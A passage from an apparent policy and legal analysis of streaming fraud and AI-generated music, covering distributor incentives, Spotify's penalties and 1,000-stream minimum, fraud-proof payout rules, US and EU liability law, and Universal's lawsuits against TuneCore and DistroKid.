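On these numbers, DistroKid is right that it gains nothing from fake plays, and one month of unpaid charges would use up the yearly fees of 44 customers. A distributor that takes a commission would earn back the same loss in about five weeks of undetected fraud. Yet CD Baby, which takes a commission, signed the industry's anti-fraud pledge and DistroKid didn't, so income per play doesn't explain who signed.

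A flat-fee distributor has more reason to worry about losing sign-ups. DistroKid has about four million users, who would bring in roughly $100 million a year at $24.99 each. Suppose 1% of them are fraudsters, and strict identity checks would drive them all away along with 5% of the honest customers. DistroKid would lose about $1 million from the fraudsters and $5 million from the honest customers. The percentages are invented, but they show how a company that dislikes fraud could still have a financial reason not to check for it.

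Track charges that a distributor can't recover from fraudsters would change this calculation. They would outweigh that $6 million if each of the 40,000 fraudsters left about 14 charges unpaid a year, which is very few for someone with thousands of songs. The charge is therefore large enough to make checks worthwhile, provided that Spotify detects the fakes and the distributor regularly ends up paying. However, a distributor can protect itself from the charge without checking anyone's identity by holding back royalties for a few months.

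### Artists who didn't buy the bots

A penalty can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. On its help pages, TuneCore answers the question "I didn't pay for streams, why am I being charged a penalty?" by explaining that a penalty notice means Spotify's fraud team has found a high number of artificial plays. EmuBands says in *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* that it has found genuine artists whose tracks somebody had added, without their knowledge, to playlists that bots play. The playlist's owner presumably wants some real musicians on it to make it look normal. The Source, another distributor, also accepts that labels are not always responsible.

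The 90% trigger protects popular artists from this better than obscure ones. A track with 10,000 real plays a month would need more than 90,000 fake ones to cross it, while a track with 100 would need just over 900. The smaller track earns about 30 cents a month, so an $11 charge would equal about three years of its income.

A rival could in theory do this on purpose. A bot playing 636 songs a day generates about 19,000 plays a month, enough to push some 20 small tracks over 90% and cost their owners around $220. Spotify might well recognise such a busy account as a bot, and there is no documented case of such sabotage. But anyone can buy plays, and the charge doesn't depend on who bought them.

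An artist can appeal by giving the distributor details of how they promoted the music, which the distributor passes to Spotify. CD Baby tells customers that it cannot reverse Spotify's or Apple's decisions, so the appeal depends on a review by the company that imposed the charge. An innocent artist may also have little evidence to offer, because it is much harder to prove that they didn't pay for bots than to produce a receipt from a legitimate promoter.

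Apple says it automatically removes an AI-generated song when most of its plays are manipulated. On the same page, it says a person always reviews suspected manipulation before anything is removed. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the automatic removal happens after the review.

The charge would be fairer if it depended on conduct over time. A service could send a warning the first time, charge only if the fake plays continue after the distributor investigates, and drop the charge if the artist reported the playlist responsible. Spotify already lets artists report suspicious playlists. An artist who never looks at their listening data could still be charged, but only after a warning.

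### The 1,000-stream minimum

Spotify pays royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in twelve months, a rule it can apply without detecting fraud or AI-generated content. CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023) describes the minimum as part of a package that also covered non-music tracks and fraud by distributors and labels. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* says the minimum discourages schemes that deliver hundreds or thousands of recordings and earn a little on each.

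A track starts earning in the month it reaches Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays, and Spotify doesn't pay for earlier months. Suppose a fraudster spreads 2 million monthly plays over 10,000 songs, or 200 each. Every song reaches the minimum in the fifth month, so the recordings earn nothing for the first four. At half a cent a play, the fraudster loses about $40,000. After that, all the songs qualify every month.

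A more careful fraudster could avoid even this loss by having the bots play 2,000 of the songs 1,000 times each in the first month, another 2,000 in the second, and so on. Every song would qualify in the month it was played, and Spotify would pay for every fake play it failed to detect. But each song in use would get about 33 plays a day instead of seven, so the minimum helps mostly by making the fraud easier to spot, provided someone is checking for it.

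Spotify also requires a minimum number of different listeners, which it keeps secret, so one account can't qualify a track for royalties by playing it 1,000 times. But generating 2 million plays a month takes about 105 accounts, and if each plays a song ten times, that song has 105 listeners at no extra cost. Smith eventually had up to 10,000 accounts. A listener minimum high enough to stop him would also exclude most small musicians.

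Small musicians already lose some income because Spotify pays no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 annual streams. According to Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024), these tracks had been earning about $0.02 a month on average and made up 0.5% of all streams. Spotify's help page now puts the average at $0.03. Spotify argues that such sums seldom reached anyone because distributors set minimum withdrawals and banks charge fees. Hypebot's *Spotify confirms royalty changes, predicts $1B more for (some) artists* lists the minimums at the time as $1 at TuneCore, $2 at DistroKid and $10 at CD Baby.

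The argument holds for the average track but not for tracks that fall just short of 1,000 streams. Twelve songs with 999 plays each would have earned around $36 a year, enough to withdraw from any of the three distributors. Distributors also pay out one balance for all services, so a few dollars from Spotify could take a musician past the withdrawal minimum. The dispute resumed in February 2026 over a report that said the rule disadvantages smaller and emerging artists. Spotify replied that people misunderstand the rule, according to RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks*.

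Spotify divides all of the money, about $40 million a year, among the remaining tracks in proportion to their plays, which raises each track's royalties by 0.5%. In the opening example, the artist with 10,000 streams would gain 25 cents a month and the large record company $1,500. A fraudster whose songs pass the minimum also gets the extra 0.5%.

### Paying out each subscriber's fee separately

Pro-rata payment is vulnerable because a bot that plays 19,000 songs a month moves 19 times as much money as a subscriber who plays 1,000, although both pay the same fee. Under user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's own contribution among the artists that subscriber played:

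payment from one subscriber = that subscriber's contribution × (plays of the artist ÷ all of that subscriber's plays)

Suppose the $1,000,000 pool in the opening example comes from 200,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, of which $5 goes to recordings. Each subscriber plays 1,000 songs, which makes the same total of 200 million streams. The fraudster adds 105 bot accounts that also pay $10 each and play only the fraudster's tracks, 2 million times in all.

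| | Pro-rata | User-centric |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster pays in subscriptions | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| The fraudster receives | $9,906 | $525 |
| Profit or loss | +$8,856 | −$525 |
| All other artists receive | $990,619 | $1,000,000 |

Under user-centric payment, each bot can redirect only the $5 it paid in, however many songs it plays. Even if the fraudster also collected the songwriting royalties, Spotify's split would return about $6.67 of every $10. The other artists get what they would have had without the fraud, even if the service detects none of the bots.

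Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule that divides each subscriber's fee separately is fraud-proof, because a new account can't pay out more than it paid in. Such a rule is also what they call bribery-proof, meaning that someone who pays real subscribers to change what they listen to can't gain more than those subscribers' fees. Bribery-proofing matters because fraudsters would have to pay real people for their listening if a service made fake accounts harder to open.

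Another payout rule splits each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists they played, no matter how often. It also resists bots, but an artist can earn more by splitting into several names. If a subscriber plays three artists, each gets a third of the fee. If one of them releases half their songs under a second name and the subscriber plays both, that artist gets two of four equal shares, or half the fee. The rule would favour anyone who can quickly generate many invented artists and get real people to play them.

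A drawback of user-centric payment is that a play is worth more when it comes from someone who listens less. In the example, an artist with 10,000 streams earns $50 if the fans play 1,000 songs a month, $100 if they play 500 and $25 if they play 2,000. Artists whose fans listen all day would lose money to artists whose fans play a few songs a week. Ghosh and colleagues show that no rule can avoid this entirely without inviting fraud. Any rule that keeps the best-paid artist's rate per play within a fixed multiple of the worst-paid artist's is open to both bots and bribery, because when every play is worth about the same, whoever plays the most controls where the most money goes.

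Their compromise, ScaledUserProp, gives every play the same value until a subscriber's plays have used up the whole fee. Further plays only divide the fee into smaller parts. The service takes its share mostly from people who listen little. In the example, a real subscriber's 1,000 plays would still pay out almost exactly $5, while a bot's 19,000 would use up its full $10. The fraudster would break even, recovering the $1,050 spent on subscriptions, and the other artists would lose $525 in total.

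In a test on a public dataset with the listening histories of about 583,000 people and 27 billion plays, ScaledUserProp gave the most even pay per play of the three fraud-proof rules, especially when the service kept a larger share of the fees. The equal split gave the least even. But a rule that lets fraudsters break even deters them less than one that makes them lose half their money. Someone who wants fake plays for chart positions or publicity could get them almost free under a break-even rule, but would lose $525 a month under the user-centric rule.

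According to the same work, relying on detection is risky under pro-rata payment, because no known method can quickly find the group of artists who profit most from suspicious listeners in every large catalogue. This limit concerns the hardest cases, and services do catch cruder schemes. But it fits Smith's case, in which no single artist stood out.

The proofs assume that the fraudster pays for the accounts. Ghosh and colleagues leave out free accounts, which cost a bot operator nothing, so any advertising money those accounts direct to the operator's songs is profit. Money from hijacked accounts and accounts bought with stolen cards is also profit. In the example, somebody with 1,000 stolen accounts could still collect up to $5,000 a month under user-centric payment and up to $10,000 under ScaledUserProp. A service that adopted either rule would still need to check its subscribers, though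 each stolen account would earn far less than the $94 it earns under the pro-rata rule.

Neither rule would stop an impersonator with real listeners. The fan who played the fake Emily Portman album on repeat was a real subscriber. If that fan had listened to little else for a month, user-centric payment would have sent nearly all of their contribution to whoever uploaded the album.

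## What are distributors and streaming services liable for now?

The penalties that Spotify and Apple charge under their contracts are mostly small. Under American copyright law, a court can order a distributor to pay far more, up to $150,000 for each work it wilfully infringes. That is about what 6,000 DistroKid customers on the cheapest plan pay in a year. But copyright only protects against copying, and most of the AI fraud described so far consists of new songs.

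| Fraud | Copyright claim against an American distributor? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| A sped-up copy of a hit | Yes, from the owner of the recording | Seldom needed |
| A new AI song on a real artist's page | No, unless it copies the artist's melody, lyrics or recordings | Misuse of the artist's name or voice |
| The uploader's own AI songs, played by bots | No | Deceptive practices or negligence, both hard to prove |

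### Copying a recording

Direct infringement means doing something that only the copyright owner may do, such as copying a recording or distributing it to the public. Honest ignorance may reduce the damages but is not a defence. A distributor copies whatever its customers upload and sends the copies to a dozen or more services, so it is an obvious target for such claims. Its usual defences are that the uploader had the right to give permission and that its computers merely carried out the uploader's instructions. Many American courts require "volitional conduct", meaning that the company itself, and not just its customer, must have caused the copying.

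A small case in New York shows how easily a distributor can be sued. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Brian White, who makes beats, let the singer Eunice Rivers use some of them on her album *Here I Am*. In return, White says, she had to keep booking him for live shows and pay him half of the proceeds. When she stopped booking and paying him, he withdrew his permission and took the album down from DistroKid. She uploaded it again, and White sued both her and DistroKid.

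DistroKid replied that Rivers had given it permission. In June 2024 a magistrate judge let the direct infringement claim against DistroKid go ahead, because if White's account was true, Rivers had no permission to give. The judge dismissed the claim that DistroKid was liable for Rivers's infringement. He did not consider whether DistroKid had engaged in volitional conduct, because the company had not argued the point properly, and he could not tell from the complaint whether a safe harbour protected it. DistroKid had to defend the direct infringement claim even though it could hardly have known about an oral agreement between two musicians.

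Under the Copyright Act, the owner of a recording can stop others from copying or altering its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that sounds similar. This right therefore covers a sped-up version of a hit but not a new song sung by a cloned voice, however convincing the clone is.

### Secondary liability after Cox

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else committed. American courts recognise two kinds in copyright. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from a customer's infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Until 2026, most appeals courts also held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew what the customer was doing and materially helped. Under that rule, a distributor that kept delivering a customer's music after receiving complaints about the customer risked being held liable.

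The Supreme Court changed this in *Cox v. Sony*. The law professor Ochoa (2026) gives the background in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Sony and other record companies had sent Cox, an American internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in two years about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox gave its subscribers 13 chances, starting with polite requests. In those two years it cut off only 32 for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total.

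On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the verdict against Cox, by 9 votes to 0 according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has little other use. Continuing to serve customers known to infringe isn't enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have let courts keep holding companies liable for deliberately aiding an infringer.

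DistroKid's service clearly has substantial lawful uses, since it carries so much legitimate music. Universal would therefore need evidence that the company encouraged infringement. Less than two weeks after *Cox*, the Supreme Court also set aside an appeals court ruling against Grande, another internet provider. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, predicts that the decision will make it harder to sue any technology company that does not itself infringe, including AI companies.

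A distributor, however, is quite different from an internet provider. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product, such as a video recorder, whose maker loses touch with it after the sale. A service provider deals with the same customers for years and can learn which of them infringe. Distributors are more involved than Cox, which only carried the data, because they receive the recording, copy it, deliver it and pay out what it earns. *Cox* narrowed the second kind of secondary liability, but record companies can still argue that a distributor infringes directly.

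Copyright owners can also still argue vicarious liability, which depends partly on how a company charges its customers. The appeals court cleared Cox of it because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling. DistroKid's flat fee gives it much the same defence. CD Baby takes a commission, so it earns more when an infringing track gets more plays. CD Baby could therefore face a greater risk of liability than DistroKid even if it checked its customers more carefully.

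Charging flat fees may not settle whether a distributor profits from infringement. *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026) reports Universal's allegation that DistroKid tolerates unauthorised uploads to enlarge its catalogue and raise its market value. The investment firm CVC agreed in July 2026 to buy a majority stake in DistroKid, in a deal that Houghton puts at $2 billion. A higher sale price is a less direct profit than a share of the royalties, and the court that cleared Cox would probably have rejected Universal's argument, but Universal sued in Delaware, where that court's decision is not binding.

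### The safe harbour

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects online companies from copyright damages over material that their users store with them. Ochoa sets out the conditions for a company that hosts users' files:

- It must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and must reasonably carry it out.
- It must not know that specific material infringes, or must remove it quickly after finding out.
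- It must remove material promptly when a copyright owner sends a valid notice.
- It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

Courts have interpreted the knowledge and profit conditions in the companies' favour. General awareness that some users infringe does not count as knowledge, and being able to delete a file is not enough to show that a company controls the infringement. Companies do not have to search for infringing files.

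It is unclear whether the safe harbour covers distributors. A distributor stores its customers' music, but its main business is sending copies elsewhere. In Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, an appeals court accepted in 2012 that converting and playing users' videos counted as part of storing them, but it left the trial judge to decide whether passing clips to a phone company also counted. Distributors similarly pass every release to other companies. The judge in White's case left open whether the safe harbour applies, so DistroKid would have to prove that it qualifies.

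Because of the knowledge condition, the DMCA encourages distributors to answer complaints quickly more than to check music before release. A distributor that screens every upload learns about specific infringing tracks and must remove them to stay protected, while one that screens nothing has less to act on. But courts do not excuse a company that deliberately avoids finding out about infringement.

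Sotomayor warned that *Cox* makes the safe harbour obsolete for internet providers, since they now face little risk of secondary liability. The safe harbour still matters to distributors, because they can be sued for their own copying. Universal alleges that DistroKid kept sending tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. If that is true, DistroKid would lose the safe harbour for those tracks, even though knowledge alone no longer makes a company a contributory infringer.

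### A new song under someone else's name

The DMCA does little for a musician whose name is on a fake, because its safe harbour and notices cover only copyright. Emily Portman's copyright complaints eventually worked against two albums that did not copy her recordings, perhaps because whoever uploaded them had named her as the copyright owner.

Her stronger argument in an American court would be the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness and often voice. Distributors would probably cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else supplied. That defence fits reasonably well, because the uploader supplies the false artist name.

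Congress excluded intellectual property claims from Section 230's protection, but appeals courts disagree about whether this includes the right of publicity. In 2007 the court that covers California decided that the exclusion applies only to federal rights, so Section 230 blocks publicity claims based on state law there. In 2021 the court that covers Delaware and Pennsylvania decided the opposite, in a case brought by Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader whose photograph had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. An impersonated musician who can choose where to sue a distributor would therefore do better in Philadelphia than in Los Angeles.

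Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which makes it illegal to distribute an imitation of someone's voice knowing that the person has not authorised it. A distributor that ignored a Nashville singer's complaint about a voice clone could be liable. The law would be much less useful to Lathe of Heaven, because "Riding High" didn't imitate the voice of the band's singer.

A band can also sue under trademark law, since its name can work as a brand. Bands and authors don't need a registered trademark to sue over a misleading use of their names in the United States, although Amazon asked Jane Friedman for one before it would act on the fake books. But courts usually hold a distributor responsible for a customer's trademark infringement only if the distributor knew about the particular fake. Ochoa predicts that companies will now use *Cox* to argue for an even narrower rule in trademark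 cases.

All of these claims also cost far more to pursue than a typical fake earns. Jason Isbell's proposed class action against Suno would spread the cost over many musicians, but Suno generates songs rather than distributing them.

### Bots and broken promises

Michael Smith's use of bots did not infringe copyright, because he owned his songs, and the fraud law he was convicted under requires an intent to defraud. A distributor that fails to notice a customer like him has no such intent, and one that believes his denials probably doesn't either.

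Deceptive-practices law is the most promising way to hold such a distributor liable. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead the public. The federal Lanham Act lets a business sue a competitor over false advertising, and many states have similar laws. These claims concern what a company says about itself, so Section 230 gives it little protection, and whoever brings them doesn't have to own the songs.

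The plaintiff still has to identify a false statement and show that it caused a loss. If a distributor advertises strong protection against fraud but does almost nothing, a musician who paid for that protection might have a good claim. A record company would have to argue that the advertisement caused it to lose royalties, when the immediate cause was somebody else's bots.

In November 2025, the rapper RBX filed a proposed class action against Spotify in California. He accused the company of negligence and unfair business practices for tolerating bots that diluted other artists' royalties. The complaint's main example is Drake, whose songs had about 37 billion streams between January 2022 and September 2025. RBX alleges that a substantial share of those streams were fake, and that some recorded as British actually came from Turkey. He does not accuse Drake of arranging the fake streams, and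 Drake is not a defendant.

Spotify replied that it does not benefit from artificial streaming, and said that only $60,000 of the $10 million that prosecutors accused Smith of taking had come from its service. If that figure is right, Spotify lost much less than its size would suggest, perhaps because it caught his bots or because he mostly avoided the service.

A class action suits this kind of loss, which is too small for most artists to sue over alone. But most musicians have a contract only with a label or distributor, not with Spotify. American courts are reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses when it has injured nobody and damaged no property. RBX's lawyers would have to convince the court that Spotify owes a duty to everyone in its royalty pool. For the unfair practices claim, they would have to answer a similar question about what Spotify actually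 did to those people.

If that argument succeeded, it would affect every streaming service that uses a pro-rata pool. A service could protect itself by detecting more bots or by switching to user-centric payment.

### European rules

European Union law requires more of online companies. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores users' material must let anyone report illegal content, and it loses its protection from liability if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Illegal content includes more than copyright infringement, so a singer can report an impersonation that breaks a country's law on names or personal rights without having to claim that it infringes copyright. As in the United States, nobody can require a company to monitor everything its users store.

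Under the DSA, the company must also tell the uploader why it removed something. Platforms that publish users' material to the public must generally let users complain and take disputes to an outside body. A distributor delivers music to other companies, so it may count only as a host, which must give its customers reasons but doesn't have to run a formal complaints process. An artist whose music was removed without explanation would have a stronger case against a company covered by the DSA than most musicians have in the United States.

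Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is stricter, but it covers fewer companies. It applies to services whose main business includes giving the public access to large amounts of copyrighted work uploaded by users, and which organise and promote that work for profit. YouTube is the standard example. These services are liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to get a licence, to block works that rights holders have identified, and to keep removed works from coming back. They must also handle complaints from uploaders and have a person review disputed removals.

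Spotify mostly licenses its music from labels and distributors, so it does not fit this description well. The directive lists audio streaming services as competitors of the platforms it was meant to cover. DistroKid doesn't fit well either, because listeners don't go there to play music. So the companies that carry most of the fraud described here seem to fall outside Europe's strongest duty to filter uploads.

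They may still face claims under general EU copyright law. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a platform can be directly responsible for users' infringement if it knows or ought to know, in general terms, that they are sharing illegal copies through it, and fails to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. The ruling concerned YouTube and a file-hosting service, so it is uncertain how the court would treat a distributor. In the United States, by contrast, *Cox* allows a company to know about infringement and do nothing without becoming a contributory infringer.

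These rules don't cover bots playing an uploader's own songs. The DSA and Article 17 both deal with illegal material, and Smith's songs were legal.

### Universal against Believe and TuneCore

Universal has concentrated on distributors. On November 4, 2024, Universal and the music companies ABKCO and Concord sued Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in New York. They sought at least $500 million and objected especially to "manipulated" audio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Believe and TuneCore for $500 million, alleging ‘industrial-scale copyright infringement’*. At the maximum damages of $150,000 a work, $500 million would require more than 3,300 infringed works.

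The complaint alleged that TuneCore delivered tracks closely resembling famous recordings, often with "sped up" or "remixed" in the title. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the changes may have helped the tracks get past detection software. The complaint also listed misspelled artist names, such as "Kendrik Laamar" and "Arriana Gramde", which a distributor could notice without an AI detector.

Frankfurt Kurnit thought that a ruling for the labels could lead to stricter review at TuneCore and its competitors, but the parties settled before any ruling, in April 2026, within weeks of *Cox*. *Cox* may have made Universal more willing to settle by weakening one of its arguments, but neither side has explained why it settled. *Universal Music Group and Believe Quietly Settled the $500 Million TuneCore Copyright*, a blog post by the smaller distributor Unchained Music, says that the terms are secret and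 that neither side has publicly promised any change in how TuneCore screens uploads. Other distributors therefore learned that Universal was prepared to sue, but little about what the law requires of them.

### Universal against DistroKid

On September 15, 2026, five months after that settlement, Universal sued DistroKid in federal court in Delaware. The complaint makes two kinds of claim. The copyright claim concerns sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings. Universal lists 1,000 recordings and expects to add thousands more as it obtains DistroKid's records.

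New AI songs do not copy Universal's recordings, so its case over them depends on the deceptive-practices claim, which concerns how DistroKid describes itself. Universal says that DistroKid presents itself as an ally of musicians against AI "slop" and manipulated streams while flooding the services with both. It also accuses the company of portraying its releases as authentic music backed by artists, Houghton reports.

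Universal has not named a total sum. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, normally range from $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,000 works, that is between $750,000 and $150 million. The higher figure is roughly eighteen months of DistroKid's subscription income at its lowest price. The company could survive that, but not comfortably if the number of recordings grew into the thousands. Universal may instead ask for its actual losses plus DistroKid's profits from the infringement.

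DistroKid asked the court on December 4 to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so some of DistroKid's arguments are more useful than others.

| DistroKid's argument | How much it is likely to help now |
|---|---|
| Universal sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition" | Little, since a rival's motive does not defeat a valid claim |
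| It does have adequate filtering | Little, because this is a dispute over facts |
| Universal points to only five cases in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that other services had not flagged, among tens of millions | Possibly a lot against the claim of a deceptive practice, but not against a claim that it copied the five |
| A flat fee gives it no reason to welcome bad actors | Some, against vicarious liability; none against direct infringement |
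| Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, would gain more from inflated streams | Little |
| CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, which it describes as Universal's own distribution arms, would face the same objections | Little in law, though it is embarrassing for Universal |
| The suit concerns a small number of its roughly four million users | Much the same as the argument about five cases |

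The market share argument is also arithmetically wrong for most fake plays. In the example with 2 million fake plays, a company with 35% of real plays would lose about $3,465 out of $350,000. It would gain only if the bots were playing its own recordings. That can happen, and RBX's example is an artist whose music Universal releases, but DistroKid's customers aren't accused of it.

The five cases may affect how much Universal can recover more than whether its claim can proceed. Wilful infringement of five recordings could cost DistroKid at most $750,000, which is also the usual minimum for infringing a thousand. If Universal can show only that DistroKid knowingly delivered those five, and the court considers the other 995 honest mistakes, the case would be worth much less than $150 million. Universal will want DistroKid's internal records so it can show that DistroKid knowingly delivered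 more.

Universal's response to the motion is due on January 15, 2027, and DistroKid's reply on February 5. If the judge lets the case continue, DistroKid would have to hand over records of complaints, removals and its detection tools. Other distributors would learn from a dismissal or a judgment against DistroKid how much a record company can force them to do, but they would learn almost nothing from another secret settlement.

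### The removals of October 2026

The lawsuit seems to have changed DistroKid's behaviour well before any ruling. The Nashville songwriter Josh Sahunta learned that his 2022 album, *Mellowdrama*, had been removed when a friend asked why he had taken it down. According to ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026), the album was greyed out on Spotify and soon disappeared from Apple Music and YouTube, and DistroKid had also frozen his royalties. Its support staff eventually told him that somebody had flagged the album for copyright infringement, but not who had complained or which recordings he had allegedly copied. Sahunta says he wrote and recorded the album himself. After he posted about the removal, other artists told him that the same thing had happened to them.

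DistroKid attributes the removals to claims from Universal, but Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, blames software that can't tell AI music from human music. Houghton suspects that DistroKid tightened its automatic enforcement because of the damages it faces and the sale to CVC.

The details fit DistroKid's account better than Gouveia's. An AI detector would not flag McGwire for using an uncleared sample, but software that compares sounds or titles with a record company's catalogue could. That software could also easily mistake licensed covers and old public-domain recordings for the company's property. Some acoustic originals could have been false matches too, or DistroKid may have used more than one kind of check.

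It is harder to show that the lawsuit caused the removals, because Universal could have sent the same claims without suing. But the timing is suggestive. Artists began reporting the losses within weeks of the complaint, and some of the songs had been streaming for years without trouble. Dylan Smith (2026) reports in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* that DistroKid was removing tracks while it sought more time to answer the complaint. The lawsuit probably didn't prompt Universal's claims, but because it concerned altered recordings, it gave DistroKid a strong reason to accept those claims without asking many questions.

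It is also unclear how many tracks DistroKid removed. The company says very few, but Houghton puts its catalogue at more than 20 million tracks, so removing one in 10,000 would affect about 2,000.

A rough calculation shows why a distributor might remove a track even when the complaint is probably wrong. Let q be the chance that the complaint is right, D the damages if the distributor keeps an infringing track, and L the value of a customer it loses by removing an innocent one. Removing the track is cheaper when

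q × D > (1 − q) × L

Suppose a wrongly accused customer would have stayed for five years at $24.99, so that L is about $125.

| Damages for keeping one infringing track | Removal is cheaper if the complaint has at least this chance of being right |
|---|---|
| $750 | 14% |
| $30,000 | 0.4% |
| $150,000 | 0.08% |

At the top rate, the distributor would save money by removing 1,000 innocent tracks to avoid keeping one infringing track. The table exaggerates the pressure to remove tracks, because rights holders don't sue over every one. If they sued and won over only one in a hundred, the threshold at the top rate would rise to about 8%, and the distributor would still save money by removing tracks that were ten times as likely to be innocent as infringing. The calculation also leaves out the artist's losses, which may be much larger than $125.

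A distributor could avoid some of these mistakes by asking the customer before removing anything, at least when a song has been available for years, but reading the replies costs money. Jesse Cannon, a producer and music marketer whom Houghton quotes, said that artists should have had a warning and a chance to contest the removal. He also said former DistroKid employees had told him that the company regards customer service as a waste of profits. His account is second-hand and he is a critic of the company, but it is consistent with a business that relies on low fees.

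The DMCA has a procedure for such disputes. A host that removes a customer's material after a copyright notice is protected from the customer's legal claims only if it promptly tells the customer and considers any formal reply (a counter-notice). If the complainant doesn't then go to court, the host must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days. The procedure would have been of little use to Sahunta, who learned about it from a friend's question and would have had to answer an unnamed complainant. DistroKid may not have been relying on the DMCA, because distributors' contracts usually let them remove music at their own discretion, which reduces their need for its protection.

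Rights holders face much less legal risk from a mistake. The DMCA allows damages against someone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing, but an appeals court in California has held that a person who honestly believed the claim is not liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. To recover damages from Universal under that ruling, a musician like Sahunta would have to prove that the company did not believe its own claim.

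## What new rules would make intermediaries act?

American law gives distributors good reason to delete a recording after a complaint, but little reason to find out who uploaded it. Lawmakers who want earlier checks can choose from five main designs. Emily Portman's case shows how they differ. *Orca*, the fake album released under her name, earned at most about $60 on Spotify, and she never managed to identify the distributor.

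| Design | What the distributor must do | When it becomes liable | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing in particular, but it pays for every fake | On delivering the album | Portman: that the album is fake and this distributor sent it |
| Duty of reasonable care | Take the precautions a sensible distributor would take | On delivering the album after skipping one | Portman: the fake, the missing precaution, and that it would have helped |
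| Notice, takedown and stay-down | Remove the album after a complaint and block copies | On ignoring the complaint or letting a copy back | Portman: that she complained and the distributor failed to act |
| Safe harbour for companies that check | Check the uploader, or lose its protection | On delivering the album unchecked | Portman: the fake. The distributor: the checks |
| Mandatory verification | Check all customers, or all above a threshold | On missing a check, even if nobody suffers | A regulator: the missing check |

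Strict liability would give Portman the simplest claim, once she had found the distributor. But a court that awarded only her lost royalties would order it to pay about $60, so the rule needs a fixed sum per fake to have any effect. Suppose that sum were $5,000, and one in every 1,000 new artist names at a distributor were false. Each new name would then carry an expected cost of $5. Asking for an email from an address on the artist's official pages, as RouteNote sometimes does, might cost $2 in staff time, so the distributor would do it even if no regulator required it.

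Under a duty of reasonable care, American courts often make a similar calculation, comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. On the same assumptions, the $2 check is worth making only if the average fake does more than $2,000 of harm. Portman's lost royalties are far below that, so her case would depend on how much the judge thought the album had harmed her reputation. She would also need the distributor's internal records to show which checks it had skipped.

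Under a notice rule, the distributor could have recalled *Orca* from every service after one complaint. Portman instead had to write to each service herself. She would get no money if the distributor acted promptly. A stay-down rule, which is a duty to keep removed material from coming back, would stop the impostor from sending the same ten files again. It would not have stopped the second fake album, which appeared a few days later with different music.

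The effect of the conditional safe harbour depends on which checks a distributor must make to qualify. If checking a passport were enough, the impostor could have shown one, and the distributor would owe Portman nothing, though she would know whom to sue. If the law also required proof of a right to the artist's name, the impostor would probably have failed the check, and a distributor that never asked for that proof would have to pay.

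Mandatory verification would not compensate Portman unless lawmakers added compensation to it. But Michael Smith owned his AI songs and they imitated nobody, so verification is the only one of these designs that would affect him without giving someone a new right to sue over fake plays.

### The economic case for liability

Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper concern who should carry the burden. In *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2003), William Landes and Douglas Lichtman consider when it is worth imposing. They think the case for making a third party liable is stronger when the infringement does more harm, the lawful uses of the third party's service are worth less, it can cheaply reduce infringement without spoiling those uses, and suing it saves a lot compared with pursuing the infringers.

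The last of these factors favours holding distributors liable, because uploaders hide behind invented names and may live anywhere, while a handful of distributors carry most independent music. Lawful use weighs against liability, since the same distributors also carry nearly all the honest independent musicians. The cost of prevention depends on the check. Confirming an artist's name takes an email, but recognising AI music by its sound is expensive and often wrong. Landes and Lichtman's test seems to support liability for skipping a particular cheap precaution much more strongly than liability for every fake that gets through.

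Assaf Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) explains what can go wrong with the stricter version. A company that can't tell wrongdoers from honest customers has to spread the damages over everyone. Imagine a distributor with 1,000 customers who each pay $25 a year, ten of whom are impostors costing it $1,000 each:

$10,000 ÷ 1,000 customers = $10 each, so the fee rises to $35

If a fifth of the 990 honest customers leave because their music doesn't earn $35, 802 customers remain, and the fee has to rise again:

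$10,000 ÷ 802 customers = $12.47 each, so the fee rises to $37.47

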